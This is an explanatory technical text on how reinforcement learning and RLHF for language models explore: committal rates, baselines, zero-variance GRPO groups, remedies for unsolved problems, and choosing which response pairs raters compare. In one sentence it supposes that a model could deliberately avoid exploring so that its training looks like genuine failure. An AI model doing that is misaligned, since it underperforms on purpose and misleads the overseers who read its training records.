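An auditor can check an indexer against full attention because a text contains a limited number of tokens. A model that learns by writing answers and receiving rewards can't be checked this way, because nobody can grade every answer it might have written. Its training depends on the answers it happens to sample. It may start with a fair chance of trying the best option and then lose that chance, or it may never sample a success.

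### How a learner stops trying the best option

The greedy learner in the opening example got stuck because it never picked at random. A learner that samples from its policy can also get stuck, even though it always has some chance of trying every option. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a choice between two options, a good one that always earns 1 and a bad one that always earns 0. The learner picks the good option with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and adjusts $\theta$ after each round.

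It uses the natural policy gradient, a version of REINFORCE that rescales the updates so that they don't shrink when the policy is nearly certain. With step size $\alpha$ and baseline $b$, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \begin{cases}\alpha\,(1-b)/p & \text{after the good option}\\ \alpha\, b/(1-p) & \text{after the bad option}\end{cases}$$

The average update is $\alpha$ whatever the baseline, so on average $\theta$ moves towards the good option at a constant speed, but individual runs can still get stuck on the bad option. Suppose $b = -1$. The bad option's reward of 0 is above the baseline, so every time the learner samples the bad option, it makes that option more likely. If $\alpha = 1$ and $p$ starts at 0.5, repeatedly sampling the bad option lowers $p$ to 0.12, 0.04, 0.015 and 0.006. The chance that the learner never tries the good option is $0.5 \times 0.88 \times 0.96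 \times 0.985 \times \dots \approx 0.41$. In simulations with this baseline, Chung and colleagues ran the learner 100 times at each of three step sizes. It got stuck on the bad option in 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs, from the smallest step size to the largest.

Whether a learner can get stuck for good depends on how fast the chance of trying the good option falls. Suppose this chance is $1/(t+1)^2$ in round $t$, as long as the learner has not yet tried the option. The probability that it never does is

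$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{(t+1)^2}\right) = \frac{1\cdot3}{2\cdot2}\times\frac{2\cdot4}{3\cdot3}\times\frac{3\cdot5}{4\cdot4}\times\dots = \frac12$$

If the chance falls only as $1/(t+1)$, the probability that the option is still untried after $T$ rounds is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{t}{t+1} = \frac{1}{T+1}$$

The probability that the learner still hasn't tried the option goes to zero over time, so the learner eventually tries it. In half of all runs it does so in the first round, but a few runs take so long that the average wait is infinite.

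Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turn this into a test for update rules. Imagine that the learner samples the same option $a$ in every round, and measure how fast the combined probability of all the other options falls. If it falls as $1/t^{\kappa}$, the committal rate of the rule on that option is $\kappa$. Formally,

$$\kappa(a) = \sup\Big\{\alpha \ge 0 : \limsup_{t\to\infty}\, t^{\alpha}\,[1-\pi_t(a)] < \infty\Big\}$$

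They prove that a learner that samples from its own policy is guaranteed to converge to the best option only if $\kappa(a) \le 1$ for every inferior option $a$.

| Update rule | Committal rate on inferior options | With exact gradients | With sampled gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 1 | Converges, with an error of about $1/t$ | Converges |
| Natural policy gradient, no baseline | Infinite | Converges exponentially fast | Can get stuck |
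| Normalised policy gradient (gradient divided by its length) | Infinite | Converges exponentially fast | Can get stuck |
| Natural policy gradient, baseline between the two highest rewards | 0 | Converges exponentially fast | Converges |

The ordinary gradient changes the sampled option's score by an amount proportional to $1-\pi(a)$, so the steps shrink as the learner becomes more certain of that option. With the natural gradient, the steps never shrink below a fixed size, and the probability of all other options falls exponentially.

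A low committal rate is necessary but not sufficient, because a learner that never updates has a rate of zero and learns nothing. Mei and colleagues prove that a rule with the same committal rate on the best option and on some inferior one cannot both be certain to find the best option and converge faster than $1/t$. Running a fast method several times and keeping the best result can reduce the risk of failure. If each run fails 40% of the time, five independent runs all fail about 1% of the time. PPO, a common method for training language models, builds on the natural gradient, and Mei and colleagues suggest that this is why such methods depend so much on the random seed. Their theorems assume noise-free rewards.

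### What a baseline does besides reducing noise

Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, as the earlier derivation showed. But it changes the individual updates, which determine what the learner samples next. In the two-option example, any baseline between 0 and 1 solves the problem, because sampling the bad option then makes that option less likely.

Chung and colleagues separated this effect from noise with three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0. They shifted the minimum-variance baseline up or down by 0.5, giving two baselines with equal variance. In 15 runs with each, the higher baseline always led to the best option, while the lower one sometimes led to the option worth 0.7. Even the minimum-variance baseline sometimes failed, because it can drop below 0.7, and the learner then reinforces the 0.7 option whenever it samples it. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 has a higher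 variance but always leads to the best option, though setting it requires knowing the two highest rewards.

A more practical baseline is the average reward under the current policy. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that with this baseline, the natural gradient converges to the best option even when rewards are noisy, if the step size is suitably controlled. Suppose the learner picks an option worth 0.7 about 99% of the time. The average reward is close to 0.7, so sampling that option again barely changes the policy. Without the baseline, each sample would still push the policy towards it in proportion to the full reward of 0.7. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so the benefit must come from making the updates less aggressive.

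The effect also occurs in tasks that require a sequence of choices. Chung and colleagues trained a learner to cross a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, with the best goal furthest away. When they lowered the baseline by 1, the learner settled on a route that reached no goal within the time limit.

Another remedy is to sample from a separate distribution that gives every option a minimum probability, and to reweight the updates to correct for the difference. Chung and colleagues prove that the natural gradient then converges with any bounded baseline, if the minimum falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt t$. This is practical for a few options, but a mathematics problem has so many possible written answers that an equal minimum for each would be close to zero.

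### Losing the best answer while the reward rises

A learner can abandon the best answer even when its gradients contain no sampling noise. The exact gradient on an answer's logit is the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average reward. A common answer that is nearly as good as the best can therefore get a larger logit increase than the best answer, if the best answer is rare. The table shows one gradient step of size 1.

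| Answer | Reward | Probability before | Push on the logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 10.0% | +0.018 | 9.7% |
| B | 0.9 | 80.0% | +0.064 | 81.5% |
| C | 0.0 | 10.0% | −0.082 | 8.8% |

The average reward rises from 0.82 to 0.83 while the best answer becomes less likely. In this example, A recovers once C has almost disappeared. Huang and colleagues construct a far worse case, which they call coverage collapse. The best answer starts with a probability of at least one in six, but REINFORCE drives that probability exponentially close to zero. The gradient towards the best answer then nearly vanishes, and the reward plateaus for an exponentially long time.

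Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues prove that this doesn't prevent the collapse. A penalty weak enough to permit a nearly optimal policy doesn't pull training back strongly until most of the coverage is gone. They propose using a strong penalty to keep the policy close to a reference for a while (100 steps in their simulation), then making the current policy the new reference and repeating the process.

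For models where only the last layer learns, they prove that versions of several common training methods then need a number of samples and steps governed by the base model's coverage. Their collapse theorem shows that a bad case exists but doesn't show that such cases are common. The resets also add no information, so they preserve a good answer that the base model can already produce but don't help find one it practically never produces.

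### Groups in which every attempt fails

For tasks with an automatic check, such as mathematics problems with known answers, the usual training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of $G$ rollouts for each problem, and the check gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. GRPO uses the group's average as the baseline and usually divides by the standard deviation, which gives the advantage

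$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of every token in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others, but limits how far one update can change the policy. If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only 1 is correct, its advantage is 3.87.

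If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. (Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) Such a zero-variance group gives no gradient from the reward. The same happens when all 16 succeed, but then the model has little left to learn from the problem.

The table gives the chance that the model gets no success from one group of 16, and from three groups over a whole training run.

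| Success rate per rollout | No success in 16 rollouts | No success in 48 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 85% | 62% |
| 0.001 | 98% | 95% |

At a success rate of 0.001, a model needs about 3,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of at least one success. A failed problem contributes nothing to training, though training on other problems may raise its success rate through the shared parameters.

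Zero-variance groups are common in practice. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) logged a run on a mathematics dataset with groups of eight. Of 16,882 training steps, 58.8% produced zero-variance groups, and the share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools, and only about 20% of prompts gave a signal.

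Such totals combine problems that the model always solves with problems that it never solves, so an engineer should log the two separately. Guo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRevise*, counted only the failures. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed all 32 attempts on 46.6% of about 14,000 mathematics problems, and the larger Qwen3-8B-Base failed all 32 on 25.8%. The models might still be able to solve some of these problems, because a model with a 5% success rate on a problem would fail 32 times in a row about 19% of the time.

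### Getting a signal from unsolved problems

The remedies differ most in the outside information they bring in. All of them need the automatic check, and some need much more.

DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards groups of attempts that all received the same reward and samples more problems until the batch is full. Liu and colleagues instead skip problems that the model solved on every attempt in the last round or two, since more than 80% of these stay solved in the next round. Both filtering methods save computation, but neither produces a correct answer to a problem that the model always fails. Other methods change the advantage. When every attempt in a group fails, Yu and colleagues use how far the model has moved from its reference at each token as a signal. This makes the gradient nonzero but adds no evidence about which answer would have been right.

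Exploration methods try to make the attempts more varied. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, add a novelty bonus to the reward. They average the model's internal vectors over each response to get a vector $h_i$ and compute

$$\text{bonus}_i = \beta\, h_i^\top \Big(\lambda I + \sum_{j=1}^{G} h_j h_j^\top\Big)^{-1} h_i$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus and $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible. Suppose seven of eight responses have the vector $(1,0)$ and one has $(0,1)$. With $\beta = \lambda = 1$, each of the seven gets a bonus of 1/8 and the unusual one gets 1/2. A group of eight failures therefore still gives a gradient, which points towards the unusual attempt. The bonus measures novelty according to the model's own representations, so an unusual mistake earns as much as an unusual insight.

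Tuyls and colleagues report results as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, their version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved as many problems with 80 attempts per problem as the version trained with GRPO did with 256.

In *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) add random noise to the model's parameters. The common alternative, raising the sampling temperature, makes unlikely tokens more frequent, but a model that ranks a wrong step above the right one still does so at any temperature. A slightly altered copy of the model may reverse the ranking. Their best method splits each group of 16 rollouts among four altered copies. Methods that used several copies generally produced fewer zero-variance groups, in which every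 rollout gets the same reward. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 43.0 to 44.0 for one model and from 45.4 to 46.9 for another. The standard errors were about 0.5 and 0.4, so the first gain could be chance.

Guo and colleagues train the model on revised versions of its failed attempts. To revise an attempt, they freeze the model and represent the tokens in the first 80% of the attempt as continuous vectors. Ten optimisation steps adjust these vectors to make the known correct answer more likely and the original wrong ending less likely, while a constraint keeps them within the range spanned by real tokens. The model then writes a new ending, and if it reaches the right answer, the revised attempt goes into the group. GRPO already uses the correct answer to grade attempts, but this method also uses it to steer them. A steered attempt may therefore reach the right answer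 by faulty reasoning, which the check would miss because it covers only the final answer.

Starting from part of a reference solution adds much more information. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, Beliaev (2026) gives the model the opening of a correct solution and has it write the rest. Only the part the model writes contributes to the gradient. A controller adjusts the length of the opening every ten steps so that about half the attempts succeed. For a success rate $p$, the variance of the rewards is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.0099 when $p$ is 0.01. In the last fifth of training, the openings shrink to zero length.

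Beliaev compared several remedies on Qwen3-1.7B, giving each the same training compute. The scores are for one unaided attempt at each of 1,000 hard problems held out from training.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
| GRPO | 30.1% |
| GRPO without the problems the model never solves | 30.8% |
| GRPO with groups of 16 instead of 8 | 31.7% |
| Imitation of reference solutions, then GRPO | 33.1% |
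| Openings of fixed length | 36.2% |
| Openings that shrink on a fixed schedule | 36.8% |
| Openings adjusted to a 50% success rate | 48.2% |

Filtering and larger groups barely helped. The share of problems solved within 16 attempts also rose, from 32.8% before training to 35.1% with GRPO and 56.3% with adjusted openings. The gain over GRPO was largest for the smallest model, at 22 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter model compared with 9 points for the 4-billion-parameter model. The compute budget excludes the sampling used to set the initial lengths. The method also needs a complete solution for every problem, and here those solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model.

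Beliaev also reports that the trained model solved about 17% of the problems it had failed in all 16 attempts before training. This is weaker evidence than the results on new problems, because the original model could already solve some of them occasionally. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time still fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time.

The same openings can be used to test why a model fails, much like forcing tokens through a neglected expert. If a model always fails a problem but often succeeds when given the first half of a solution, it can do the later steps but has trouble finding the earlier ones. If it fails even when given most of the solution, more exploration is unlikely to help.

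Curricula choose problems according to what the model can currently do. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first let the model attempt every problem 256 times. They then pick 10 problems that it solves only after dozens of attempts and 10 that it narrowly fails to solve, and a teacher supplies worked solutions. The model learns to imitate these 20 solutions, then trains with GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. If most problems are still unsolved, that range includes easier ones, because a batch of only unsolved problems would give almost no signal. They run this cycle three times.

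The results below come from different models and tests, so the sizes of the gains do not rank the methods.

| Remedy | Outside information besides the check | Result compared with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering (Beliaev) | None | 30.8% against 30.1% on new problems |
| Novelty bonus (Tuyls and colleagues) | None | Same AIME pass rate with 80 attempts as with 256 |
| Parameter noise (Venkatkrishna and colleagues) | None | Average score 1.0 to 1.5 points higher |
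| Revised failures (Guo and colleagues) | None, but the known answer also steers the attempts | 35.8% against 32.8% on average for Qwen3-8B-Base |
| Partial solutions (Beliaev) | A full solution for every problem | 48.2% against 30.1% on new problems |
| Curriculum with a teacher (Cai and colleagues) | 20 worked solutions per cycle | pass@256 higher by 10.3 points on average |

An engineer who has reference solutions should probably use them, since the one direct comparison shows a large gain. Without them, the realistic options are the novelty bonus and parameter noise, but both work only if the model sometimes produces the right answer.

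### Can training go beyond what the base model could sample?

If a model learns only from its own successes, reinforcement learning might just make it better at producing answers it could already find. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that this happens. It tested six algorithms and found that the base models could already sample the solutions that the trained models produced. The range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, widened the range. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) also cites the finding that base models catch up with trained ones when both get many attempts, but says that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities is still debated.

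Training can raise a model's success rate on single attempts while making it less likely to solve a problem within many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, and after training the rates are 100% and 0.01%. The average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 25.5% to 50%, but average pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, has fallen from 96% to 51%. Tracking only single attempts would miss this loss, so it makes sense to also compare the two models' pass@$k$ at a large number of attempts $k$.

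The opposing view is that training can combine skills into solutions that the base model would practically never produce. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) supports this view with theory and experiments. Suppose a problem takes 20 independent steps and the base model gets each right 60% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. But the model can still get feedback from easier problems that use the same steps. If training on those raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it solves the long problem 36% of the time. Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, since the base model could already do each step some of the time.

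Cai and colleagues also present their results as evidence that training can go beyond the base model. Across five models, their curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. But ordinary training in the same experiments lowered it by 0.5 points, as the sceptics would predict, and the curriculum included solutions from a teacher. Beliaev's gains also relied on a stronger model's solutions. These results show that reinforcement learning can build on a small amount of outside help, but they do little to refute the sceptics' claim about unaided training.

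The evidence from Tuyls and colleagues counts more directly against that claim, because their novelty bonus used no outside solutions. The bonus removed the decline at large $k$, and the trained model wrote responses that the base model was much less likely to write. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training widened the range of problems a model could solve. The experiments described here used models that are small by current standards, so they are weak evidence about long training runs on much larger ones. A model might also deliberately avoid exploring, and its training records could then look like those of a model that couldn't find the answer.

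As with coverage, the number of attempts an answer would take is what matters in practice. Part of the disagreement comes from treating "could already sample" as a yes-or-no question. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyzes the dependence on the base model theoretically, using a simplified language model in which only the last layer is trained and each prompt has one correct response of $N$ tokens. If the base model gives the correct response probability $\alpha$, a form of policy gradient can raise this to $1-\varepsilon$ using a number of reward checks that grows roughly as $1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon$. If the base model does no better than guessing among $k$ possible tokens at each position, $\alpha$ is $k^{-N}$, and the number of checks can grow exponentially with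 the length of the response.

Rewards for intermediate steps remove this barrier. Similarly, guessing a 20-digit code can take up to $10^{20}$ tries if the lock shows only whether the whole code is right, but at most 200 if it shows whether each digit is right in turn. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's experiment, the probability of correct responses that started near zero stayed there with a reward for the final answer alone, but rose with rewards after each token. Such rewards require a way to check whether an unfinished answer is still on the right track, which is much harder to build for a proof than for a lock code.

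Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate the number of answers that someone must grade from the number that the model must generate. They measure how well a base model covers the best policy $\pi^*$ by

$$C = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the best policy gives an answer a probability of 50% and the base model gives it 0.0005%, $C$ is at least 100,000. A learner that deliberately seeks informative answers can manage with a number of graded answers that doesn't depend on $C$. But Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm in their framework must generate at least about

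$$\min\big(C,\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\big)$$

answers, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. Poor coverage therefore doesn't make learning impossible, but it can make it unaffordable.

The same division appears when Tuyls and colleagues use their method without training. The model generates a large pool of answers, and the program sends only a varied selection to the checker. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this made checking more than 50% more efficient on four of the tasks, although the model still had to generate the whole pool. The reduction in checking effort is negligible when a program compares final answers, but it can be considerable when experts do the grading.

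## Choosing which responses people compare when training a reward model

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but a person has to judge whether a summary is clear or a refusal is reasonable. People can judge only a small share of what a language model writes, so developers train a reward model to predict people's judgements and use the reward model's scores as the reward. This adds another selection step, because the reward model learns only from the responses that people see.

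### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a reference model, a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. The loop then has four steps:

1. The model writes two responses to a prompt.
2. A rater picks the better one.
3. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to write responses with high scores.

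The Bradley–Terry model links the choices to rewards. It assumes that every response $y$ has a hidden reward $r(y)$, and that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+e^{r(y')}} = \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, the model predicts a 50% chance that the rater picks either one. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. The loss for one comparison is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the reward model gave the rater's choice. If $P$ was 60%, the gradient pushes the chosen response's reward up and the other's down, each with a strength of 0.4.

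Step 4 usually includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy with the best balance between score and penalty is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that the reference model writes once in 10,000 times should end up with a probability of 69% if its reward is 1 above all the others, so rare responses can matter a lot. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) merges steps 3 and 4. It rearranges the formula to express the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant, then fits the policy directly to the raters' choices.

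### Scores for responses nobody compared

The loss depends only on differences in reward between responses that a rater compared. As Li and Yan (2025) note in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, adding the same number to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes none of the choice probabilities. Adding a number to the rewards of only some responses also leaves the loss unchanged if raters never compared those responses with the others. Suppose raters compare A with B, and C with D. Adding 10 to the rewards of both C and D doesn't change the predicted choice in either comparison, but it can move C's reward from below A's to far above it. If no rater saw a fifth response, E, any reward for E fits the data equally well.

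The reward model is a neural network, so it still scores E, based on how E resembles the responses that raters compared. That score may be a good guess, but testing the reward model on more pairs from the same source won't show whether it is. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) cites research showing that high accuracy on such pairs does not guarantee good behaviour from a policy trained on the scores.

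Once the language model has trained on the reward model's scores, raters comparing its new responses will quickly find overrated ones but hardly ever find underrated ones. Take the response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 again, with $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose it is exactly as good as the others. If the reward model scores it 1 too high, training raises its probability to 69%, and raters will see it often in the next round. If the score is 1 too low, its probability falls to about 1 in 220 million.

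### Fixed, periodic and online collection

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, from online RLHF, which gathers more during training. Google DeepMind's Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, also tested an intermediate form, periodic RLHF. Their three schemes differ in which model writes the pairs:

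| Collection | Model that writes the pairs | When that model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Reference model | Never |
| Periodic | Latest retrained model | Every 25,600 pairs |
| Online | Current model | Every 64 pairs |

Periodic collection retrains the reward model and the language model from their starting points each time, so collecting more often takes more computation. The online version instead makes small adjustments to both models.

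Fresh pairs help even if nobody tries to make them informative. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, attribute this to improving coverage. The first batch improves the policy a little, and the improved policy writes good responses more often, so people's choices in the next batch give more information about the differences between good responses. Let $C$ measure how poorly the reference model may cover the best policy. In their simplified setting, a learner that sees only the reference model's responses can need about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to reduce its error to $\varepsilon$, while online DPO needs about $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. For an error of 0.01, that is $10{,}000\,C$ comparisons versus $4.6\,C$, ignoring constants.

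However, $C$ appears in both formulas. The online learner improves this quickly only if each batch is larger than a threshold of about $C$, which can grow exponentially with the distance between the reference model and the best policy.

### What passive sampling misses

Passive sampling takes pairs straight from the current model, without doing anything to make them more varied. Suppose a model asks a clarifying question in 0.01% of its responses, and raters would like it to do so more often. In 10,000 pairs (20,000 responses), a clarifying question appears twice on average and has a 14% chance of never appearing.

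Two appearances are also too few to give a reliable estimate of how often people prefer the clarifying question. If its reward is 1 higher than its rivals', it wins each comparison 73% of the time, so it has a 47% chance of losing at least one of the two. Estimating its win rate to within ten percentage points takes about 76 comparisons, and a developer would have to collect about 380,000 pairs to get that many. Online updates can reduce the number of pairs needed if the clarifying question wins its first few comparisons, but they increase it if the question loses them.

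Unlike a zero-variance group, a pair without the best response still gives a gradient, because the rater has to pick one of the two. The reward model keeps getting better at ranking the usual responses, so an engineer who watches its accuracy will see it improve.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that passive sampling can fail for a very long time. In their example, which has two possible responses, the reference model hardly ever gives the better one. With a fixed probability, online DPO stays well short of the best policy for at least $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ comparisons, which is about 260 for $\beta = 0.02$, 134,000 for $\beta = 0.01$ and 36 billion for $\beta = 0.005$. Li and Yan cite 0.01 to 0.02 as the best values of $\beta$ for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, although the meaning of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the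 rewards.

The two theoretical results are compatible. Kim and colleagues prove that convergence is fast once batches are large enough to include the rare response, and in the case that Xie and colleagues construct, batches must be exponentially large to include it.

### Optimistic bonuses

Active exploration changes which responses raters see. One common principle is optimism, which treats each option as if it were as good as the evidence allows. In the opening example, the greedy learner had estimates of 0.5 for A and 0.1 for C. If the estimate for A is accurate to within 0.05 and the estimate for C only to within 0.9, the optimistic values are 0.55 and 1.0, so an optimistic learner tries C. If C turns out to be bad, its margin of error shrinks and the learner goes back to A.

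A language model has too many possible responses to keep a separate margin for each, so XPO, by Xie and colleagues, adds a single term to the DPO loss instead. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference model writes the other. The extra term lowers the probability of the responses the reference model wrote. Probabilities add up to one, so this moves some probability to responses the reference model seldom writes, unless the comparisons count against them. Under certain conditions on the difficulty of the problem, XPO provably comes close to the best policy even if the reference model covers it poorly.

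That guarantee weakens quickly as the range of possible rewards grows. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of comparisons in all earlier guarantees of this kind grows exponentially with the range $R$ between the worst and best rewards. This is because comparing a response with a much worse one gives little information. The table compares two responses whose rewards differ by 1. The last column gives the number of comparisons each response needs for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

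| Rival's reward | Response with reward 0 wins | Response with reward 1 wins | Comparisons per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | about 66 |
| −8 | 99.97% | 99.99% | about 80,000 |

If the rival always comes from the reference model, the comparisons become less informative as the policy improves. Chen and colleagues therefore switch periodically to a better policy for generating the rival. They prove that, if the choice probabilities are linear in known features, the number of comparisons needed then grows as $R^7$ rather than exponentially. But for moderate $R$, the theorem doesn't show that the new method needs fewer comparisons, because $R^7$ is larger than $e^R$ until $R$ reaches about 21. At $R = 10$, $R^7$ is 10 million and $e^R$ is about 22,000.

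Their experiments support the explanation, though the effect is modest. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds of DPO. The final model beat the reference model 91.2% of the time when the current policy wrote both responses in each training pair, and 89.4% of the time when the reference model wrote one of them.

Comparing two responses from the current policy can also miss the best response. Li and Yan show this for VPO, another method with an optimistic bonus. Suppose response A is worth 1, B and C are worth 0, and the bonus depends on how uncertain each response's advantage over A is. If the first pair doesn't include A, the advantages of B and C over A are both highly uncertain, so the bonus makes both more likely. The next pair is then probably B and C. Comparing them provides no information about A, so the uncertainty and the bonus remain. With a probability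 of at least 16%, VPO misses A for $\tfrac12 e^{R/\beta}$ rounds, which is about 240 million if $R/\beta$ is 20.

The remedy is to compare a response from the latest policy with one from the policy before it, and to measure uncertainty relative to that earlier policy. Each comparison then reduces the uncertainty that the bonus is based on. The total loss during learning no longer depends exponentially on the rewards or on $\beta$, but the proof covers only a short list of options with no prompts.

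### When a bonus favours familiar responses

In one common formulation, the reward model gets a bonus for raising the best achievable value of the step 4 objective. This should inflate the scores of untested responses, but Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that it doesn't. Adding the same number to every score raises the bonus without changing the predicted choices or the policy. They prove that with the usual KL penalty, training with the bonus leads to the same policies as training without it.

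With other penalties, the bonus can make things worse. For a penalty based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of how much two distributions differ, the bonus reduces to $\sum_y\sqrt{\pi(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, which is highest when the policy copies the reference model. Adding a term that depends on the reference model corrects this by offsetting the penalty's pull toward that model. One corrected bonus is the average of $\sqrt{1.5-\pi(y)}$ over the reference model's responses. The table shows both bonuses for a prompt with two possible responses, which have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under the reference model.

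| Policy's probabilities | Common bonus | Corrected bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.60 | 1.14 |

The criticism applies more to the formal theory than to the programs people run. In practice, XPO and similar methods use approximations, and Li and colleagues show that the resulting bonuses do favour rare responses.

They also tested the uncorrected bonus without those approximations. With the Hellinger penalty, a Llama model beat its reference model 71.1% of the time with no bonus, 68.2% with the uncorrected bonus and up to 73.3% with a corrected one. With the KL penalty, it won 73.1% of the time with no bonus, 72.4% with XPO and 75.0% with the best corrected version. The gain was larger where rare responses mattered most. When the researchers trained only on mathematics problems that the reference model had failed to solve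 in two attempts, the share of test problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 56.9% with DPO to about 62% with the corrected bonuses.

A newer bonus, from *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), depends on the comparisons collected so far. The method, DEPO, represents each pair of responses by the difference between the model's internal vectors for them. The bonus is large when past comparisons contain few differences in that direction. DEPO uses the same kind of formula as the novelty bonus of Tuyls and colleagues, but applies it to pairs and to the whole history. The table shows the paper's results for DEPO after three rounds. POPO is the method of Chen and colleagues.

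| Method | Wins over reference model | AlpacaEval 2 | Easy coding | Medium coding | Hard coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 72.5% | 36.1 | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 72.9% | 38.2 | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| POPO | 73.2% | 40.1 | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 74.1% | 41.6 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

The uncertainty in the first column is about half a point, so the bonuses together add little there. The gains are clearer on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, and on medium coding problems.

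### Sending the most disputed pair to a rater

Bonuses change what the model writes, but another approach is to generate more responses than raters could judge and pick the most useful pair for them to compare. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had Gemini Nano, a small language model, write 100 candidate responses per prompt and compared several ways of picking two. They estimated uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of ten small reward predictors trained on the same comparisons.

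Picking the pair on which the predictors disagreed most worked very well at first but later fell far behind. Double Thompson sampling, which draws two predictors at random and takes the response each one rates highest, did best in the long run. It needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match passive sampling with 30,000. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that the first method kept choosing responses whose exact quality was uncertain but which were already known to be poor.

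The language model itself never changed in those experiments. Asghari and colleagues trained it too, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 prompts. Their method works as follows:

1. The current language model writes 16 candidates for a prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs.
2. An ensemble of 100 predictors estimates, for each pair, the probability that a rater would prefer the first response.
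3. The program sends the pair with the highest variance among these estimates to the rater.
4. After every 64 choices, the program updates the reward model, the ensemble and the language model.

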